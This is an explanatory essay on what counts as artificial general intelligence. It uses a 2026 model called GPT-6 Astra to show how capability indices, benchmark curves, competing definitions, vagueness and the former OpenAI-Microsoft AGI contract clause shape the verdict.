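Since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, single benchmarks have often gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved within about a year, as ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026. Combined measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen more evenly. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates this index from many benchmarks. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 and 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

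Epoch AI estimates that the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The rise sped up around the time when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering, but the index has hardly jumped since. At that rate, we would have expected Astra to score about 166.

The two patterns are compatible because of how the index works. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and it assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability passes difficulty:

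expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is the steepness of the benchmark. The rows below are for an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a steepness of 0.4. If the index rises by 15 points a year, the rows are four months apart.

| Index | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 145 | 2% |
| 150 | 12% |
| 155 | 50% |
| 160 | 88% |
| 165 | 98% |

Nothing unusual happened to the underlying capability during the eight months in which the score on this benchmark rose from 12 to 88 per cent, though someone who watched only this benchmark might suspect a breakthrough.

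However, a steadily rising index doesn't prove that generality grew steadily. The spacing of its points depends on the assumed curve, and another formula could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. Like other measures of performance, the index also doesn't separate better learning from more thorough preparation. It might not show a general mechanism that helped only a little when it first appeared.

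AI Impacts measures jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equal. By this measure, Astra's extra point on the index equals less than a month. Chess programs jumped just over five years in 2007, and in technology generally AI Impacts had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years. It therefore says we would need a special reason to expect such a large jump from AGI, and considers several possible reasons.

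One suggestion is that intelligence rests on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it gains everything at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused large jumps. Another suggestion is that any invention takes the number of such things from zero to one, so the first general intelligence would be a jump by definition, and a very important one if it could do every science. AI Impacts replies that inventions usually start high only on measures nobody cared about. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, but people hadn't been trying to build wide flying machines. On measures that matter, such as the ability to make money, people have usually already made progress by other means. Mathematics is an example as of late 2026, since a fully general AI system would replace systems that already prove new theorems.

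AI Impacts also considers whether uneven skills could lead to sudden progress. A self-driving car has to be adequate at everything before it can go out alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. Cyclists' safety could therefore improve suddenly when such cars are introduced, even if every component had improved slowly. Similarly, if an AI system lacked only one ability, such as lasting memory, adding it could let the system do many new jobs at once. AI Impacts doubts that such effects are often large, since people usually adopt a new technology for some parts of a job before it can do the whole.

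### Sudden arrival and difference in kind

If a company replaces a model that gets 80 per cent of steps right with one that gets 99 per cent right, after a single very large training run, its customers will suddenly find that long tasks that almost always failed now usually succeed. But the two models have the same kind of ability, and the company could have built any number of models in between.

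The clock-arithmetic network is an example of the reverse. Adding angles differs in kind from memorizing sums, because it works for every pair of numbers and not just the memorized ones. But the network moved gradually from memorized sums to adding angles, and for thousands of training passes it had some of both, so any exact moment chosen for when it acquired the method would be arbitrary.

Our ancestors may have acquired a new kind of mechanism whose influence spread over a million years, or they may only have become better at copying one another, with results that then appeared quickly. Skulls and stone tools can help to date the results, but they don't show how the toolmakers' minds worked. To find out, researchers would have to identify the mechanism in people and check whether chimpanzees have a weaker version of it. Researchers can already make this kind of check in neural networks.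 So far they have found methods for particular tasks, such as copying a name or adding hours on a clock, but nothing that would make a system general by itself.

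## What a precise definition of general intelligence must settle

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived, although most of them were looking at the same test results. They disagreed largely because they used different definitions. The definition "the ability to handle, or learn to handle, problems across a very wide range of domains" is precise enough to exclude a chess engine, but not to determine whether Astra qualifies. A definition that can determine this has to settle at least eight further questions. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible definitions.

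### Eight choices that change the verdict

#### Which tasks count

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which includes paid childcare but may not include looking after one's own children. The charter also doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of work against another. Suppose a town has 40 office workers who each earn $3,000 a month and 60 manual workers who each earn $1,000, and a machine outperforms all the office workers but can't do manual work. The machine isn't AGI if we count workers, because it outperforms people at only 40 per cent of the town's work, but it is AGI if we count wages, because that work earns $120,000 of the town's $180,000, or two-thirds.

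A single word can have the same effect. Fortune (2025) gives OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human, which would exclude physical work such as lifting bricks. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, along with the specialised know-how that employers pay for. Agüera y Arcas thinks one task is enough. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. If it is true of machines, Astra has general intelligence, but so did models released years earlier.

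#### Present performance or the ability to learn

A trainee nurse on her first day would fail a test of what nurses can do, though she may be able to learn all of it. Astra, by contrast, can already do a great deal, but it's less clear what else it can learn. In Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis complains that companies train their models and then freeze them before release. He wants systems that keep learning from experience.

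A definition based on learning must also specify whether learning within a session is enough, as it was for Astra's games, or whether what is learned must last for months.

#### How much time, data and computing

Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it was more efficient by that measure. But its best run cost about $340 a game, about 27 times the roughly $13 for a person's time. It also cost about 500,000 times as much as the electricity to run a player's brain, which ARC Prize estimates at 0.067 cents a game. This last comparison is unfair to Astra, because OpenAI's prices have to cover much more than electricity. But even a fairer comparison would require us to choose which resource matters when we measure efficiency.

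A definition must also settle whether the amount of training data matters. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and still learn and reason better. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet fails, whatever it scores afterwards. Some definitions also take speed into account. Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. That advantage matters much more if we ask how much a system can do in a given time than if we ask what it can do eventually.

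#### Tools, harnesses and copies

A definition must also specify what counts as part of the system. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize treats Astra's results with code and other tools as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. A fair comparison would require giving people the same tools. The system people use may also differ from the one tested. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports OpenAI's warning that Astra may behave differently in ChatGPT, where it has different instructions and tools.

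A definition must also settle whether many copies working together count as one system. The roughly ten thousand agents that worked for 88 hours on the equations for fluid flow spent about 880,000 hours in total, equivalent to a century of nonstop work. If they count as one system, we should compare them with a large university department rather than one mathematician. They also ran on an internal OpenAI model that was more capable than Astra. The AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

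#### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

The word "most" in OpenAI's charter means a system could count as generally intelligent and still be useless at nearly half of all valuable work. Hassabis sets a much stricter standard. He calls current models "jagged intelligences" because they can win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad and then get an elementary question wrong, and he says a truly general system shouldn't be so uneven.

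Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores on ten abilities and set AGI at 100 per cent, so a system must get full marks on every ability to qualify. Strength in one ability can offset weakness in another in the overall score, but it can't make the system count as AGI. If the requirement were 90 per cent, a system with no lasting memory could qualify by getting full marks on the other nine abilities.

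#### Which humans to compare with

ARC Prize compares machines with members of the public, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all such adults. Hassabis asks for all the cognitive abilities humans have, and his proposed "Einstein test" suggests he has exceptional humans in mind. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes a version in which engineers would train a model only on what people knew before 1901, then see whether it could produce Einstein's 1905 discoveries, including special relativity. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes a version with a 1911 cut-off and general relativity as the target.

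Almost everyone who has ever lived would fail either version. The test is still reasonable, since Hassabis wants to know what a human brain can do at its best, but a machine could match every adult we have met in every respect and still fail it. Others set a standard that current models already meet. *Are Current Large Language Models Already AGI?* describes a 2026 essay in *Nature* arguing that language models had reached both the level of the Turing test and the level of experts.

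#### How reliable success must be

Saying that a system "can" do a task doesn't specify how often it succeeds. In an example from Huxiu, the time an AI model can work alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These figures are best treated as an illustration, not a measurement of Astra. They show that the same model could meet a definition that requires a full day's independent work or fall far short of it, depending on the required success rate, which most definitions don't specify.

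The success rate a definition should require depends on the task. If a computer can check the answer, as with many proofs, a system that succeeds one time in ten may be very useful, because we can throw away the failures. But a pilot who lands safely four times out of five is far too unreliable, because a crash can't be undone.

#### Behaviour or mechanism

Block's machine, which has a stored reply for every possible conversation, is a reason to look at how a system works as well as what it does. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) takes this approach and lists 23 structural requirements. One is that a system's symbols must connect to something in the world, not just to other symbols. Bakshi argues that no single design advance could meet all 23.

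Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, and he lists a feature as a requirement only if a system without it would fail in some domains. He therefore has to identify general intelligence by its effects before he can say what structure it needs. If a machine handled every domain without one of his 23 features, he would have to remove that feature from the list. Deutsch and Ruthenis have less of this problem because they define general intelligence by what goes on inside a mind, but that makes it much harder for an outsider to tell whether a machine has it.

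### Five definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and noted that none of these tests is generally accepted. The Society separated direct tests of Astra from estimates, results of earlier models, and abilities that nobody has tested comparably. According to Diario TI, it concluded that the evidence does not yet justify calling Astra AGI.

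This separation matters because the lack of a test result doesn't mean that a system failed the test. The AGI Society's figures for ARC-AGI-3 match ARC Prize's own and are direct evidence about Astra. The Society's entry for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, relies on earlier GPT models. In 2025, for example, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that GPT-4.5 could pass a Turing test. Astra would probably pass too, but this is an inference from the earlier models' results.

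The table applies five published definitions to Astra.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Partial success on computer and office tasks; no comparison with people across most jobs | Undecided |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | Fewer moves than the typical player on 96% of levels of ARC-AGI-3; most skills untested | Undecided |
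| Deutsch | Ability to create explanations of anything explicable, with problems and motives of its own | No accepted test, and no clear record of such choices | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | No published score; lasting memory is doubtful | Probably unmet |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities, used consistently | Hassabis still places AGI in the future | Unmet, by his account |

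#### OpenAI's charter

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI. The company reported that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office work and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. To tell whether Astra outperforms people, we would also need to know how people do on the same tasks. The tests also cover only work on a computer. If physical work counts, Astra would have to beat people at nearly everything else to outperform them at most work.

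OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is closer to the company's charter. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found no GDPval result for Astra in either the announcement or the document describing the model's safety tests. The newsletter rightly adds that a high score would not have proved much by itself, since the tasks are much shorter than a job that someone holds for months.

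#### Chollet and ARC Prize

ARC Prize requires a system to learn "any skill a human can", so a single skill that Astra can't learn would show that it falls short, but no finite number of successes could prove that it meets the requirement. A trade that takes a person a year to learn could plausibly be such a skill, but small grid games can't test that. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. He doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is supposed to be general.

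#### Deutsch

Deutsch told Altman that solving quantum gravity and explaining why it chose the problem would convince him that a system was an AGI. Astra hasn't done this, but Deutsch doesn't require it of every AGI. ARC Prize's planned work on testing open-ended invention might provide better evidence, but it wouldn't show whether a system had invented something for its own reasons.

#### Hendrycks and colleagues

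Whether Astra meets this definition is easier to predict, because a single weak ability would disqualify it. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and Astra is likely to have the same weakness if OpenAI freezes its parameters before release, as companies normally do. Even if the testers gave Astra credit for saved notes, it would still need full marks on the other nine abilities, and GPT-5 was well short on several of them.

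#### Hassabis

In February 2026 Hassabis said that AI systems lacked consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, and that AGI was five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). Two weeks after Astra's release, Google DeepMind still described AGI as close, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). By late October Hassabis expected it within two to three years, according to 程. He therefore thinks that AI has not yet met his definition, though he also chairs Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

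His definition may also be less fixed than he says. He says it has never changed and requires *all* human cognitive abilities, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, paraphrases him as asking for human-level cognition across a *broad range* of abilities. That standard would be considerably easier to meet, and Astra might be closer to it.

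#### The same facts with a different verdict

The consultancy Forrester takes the opposite view to the AGI Society in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts base their verdict on Astra's ability to learn, collaborate and build tools. They accept that Astra retains what it learns only for a session and collaborates unreliably, so they disagree with the sceptics more about how much an AGI must be able to do than about Astra itself.

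Forrester accuses critics such as the AI researcher Gary Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the Hendrycks definition, but when Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Marcus instead cited ten demanding tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up. The two had agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester is right that people should stick to one definition while they argue. But Marcus didn't need to switch definitions to deny that Astra is AGI, since it probably fails the Hendrycks definition too.

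### Clear cases without a sharp edge

"AGI" is ambiguous because people use it with different meanings, but we can fix that by saying which one we intend. It is also vague, which is harder to fix. A word is vague if it has clear cases but no sharp boundary. For example, a man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half metres isn't, but no particular millimetre separates tall from not tall. Choosing the definition "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" still leaves "AGI" vague, because we have to specify what counts as a piece of work and how much better the machine must be.

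The AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who sets out from New York doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because every reasonable boundary is thousands of kilometres to the west. The vague boundary starts to matter when she gets close. Her passengers may then argue about whether they have arrived, because one means the city and another means all nine counties of the region.

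The same thing has happened with AGI. In 2010, any existing machine would have been classified the same way under every definition in the table, so researchers could use the term without choosing a definition. Astra is capable enough that the choice now matters. We should expect more argument as AI systems improve, even if nobody changes their mind about what the term means.

Huxiu instead argues that if a machine had really crossed the threshold, people would have stopped arguing, so the amount of disagreement shows that AGI has not arrived. But people can disagree just as much about a machine slightly past the threshold as about one slightly short of it. Disagreement suggests only that a machine is near the threshold or that people have different thresholds in mind. A machine that outdid everyone at everything might end most of the disputes, but several definitions require much less than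 that.

Irving's comparison doesn't show that general intelligence itself has no sharp boundary, because people can also disagree about a precise fact they don't know. Two walkers in a forest may disagree about whether they have crossed a national border, even though surveyors have fixed it to the centimetre. Those who think general intelligence is a difference in kind would say that the debate about Astra is similar, and that we lack an instrument to find the boundary. But they would need to show that the boundary exists, whereas the vagueness of everyday words is enough to explain the disagreement.

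### A contract that needed a yes or no

Money sometimes depends on what counts as general intelligence. For several years, the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how it changed. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology.

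The charter's definition was of little use for this purpose, because the two companies could have argued for years about what counted as "most economically valuable work". According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, they had agreed on a more measurable test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

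This is a cut-off set by convention, like the age of majority, and it has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow program that sold advertisements very well could in principle earn $100 billion, and a machine as capable as any human might earn nothing if its makers gave it away. The test suited a contract because it protected the investors' return. But it left room for dispute because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, which somebody would have had to judge before the money came in.

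Who would decide whether AGI had been reached also mattered. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried it might do so too early. Neither company was a neutral judge, because OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared and Microsoft stood to gain if it was not. Under the new agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI still makes the declaration, but an independent panel of experts must verify it.

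The new agreement also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including those developed after AGI, until 2032. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft also depended on the panel's verdict.

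On 27 April 2026 the companies removed the remaining AGI terms from their contract. OpenAI (2026) says the payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the contract no longer provides for a panel or requires OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

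Four months later Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler reports that when they asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and if the panel had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the research methods about four years early. That clause was gone by the time Brockman spoke, so the panel did not have to decide whether AGI had been reached.

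The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says that the negotiations behind the change began because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might break their contract. The companies replaced a word they couldn't define with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check.

### Should we stop using the term?

Some people think everyone should do the same. Days before Astra's release, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Siegler also considers it marketing. LeCun and his colleagues want to replace the term with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, while Dhar and colleagues would measure generality without mentioning intelligence.

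The case for dropping the term "AGI" is that it makes claims sound more definite than they are. Companies can announce AGI and critics can deny it without either side specifying what has been achieved or what is missing. Musser reports that some people now use "AGI" to mean an intelligence far above the human level, or even a conscious machine, so a listener may hear a much bigger claim than the speaker intended. Anyone can check a more specific claim, such as that Astra needs fewer moves than a typical person to learn certain games, and it is more useful to a customer or a government than the claim that Astra is AGI.

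A defender of the term can reply that vague words are often useful. Doctors talk about health and economists about poverty, although neither word has a precise boundary, and both professions use more exact measures when they need them. Researchers adopted "AGI" to distinguish attempts to build a machine that can do almost anything from attempts to build a better chess program, and the term is still useful for that.

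Replacing the term "AGI" would also leave the old questions open. The definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence depends on which tasks are useful, and a measure of generality depends on which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Researchers would still have to answer these questions before they could say whether one system is more general than another.

The objections are strongest when a decision depends on the term, as in a contract or a law, because people with something to gain will argue over what it covers. The drafters would do better to name a particular ability, a test and a person to judge the result. The term does less harm in ordinary discussion, as long as people who say a machine has reached AGI also say which tasks they mean, whom they are comparing it with and how often it has to succeed.
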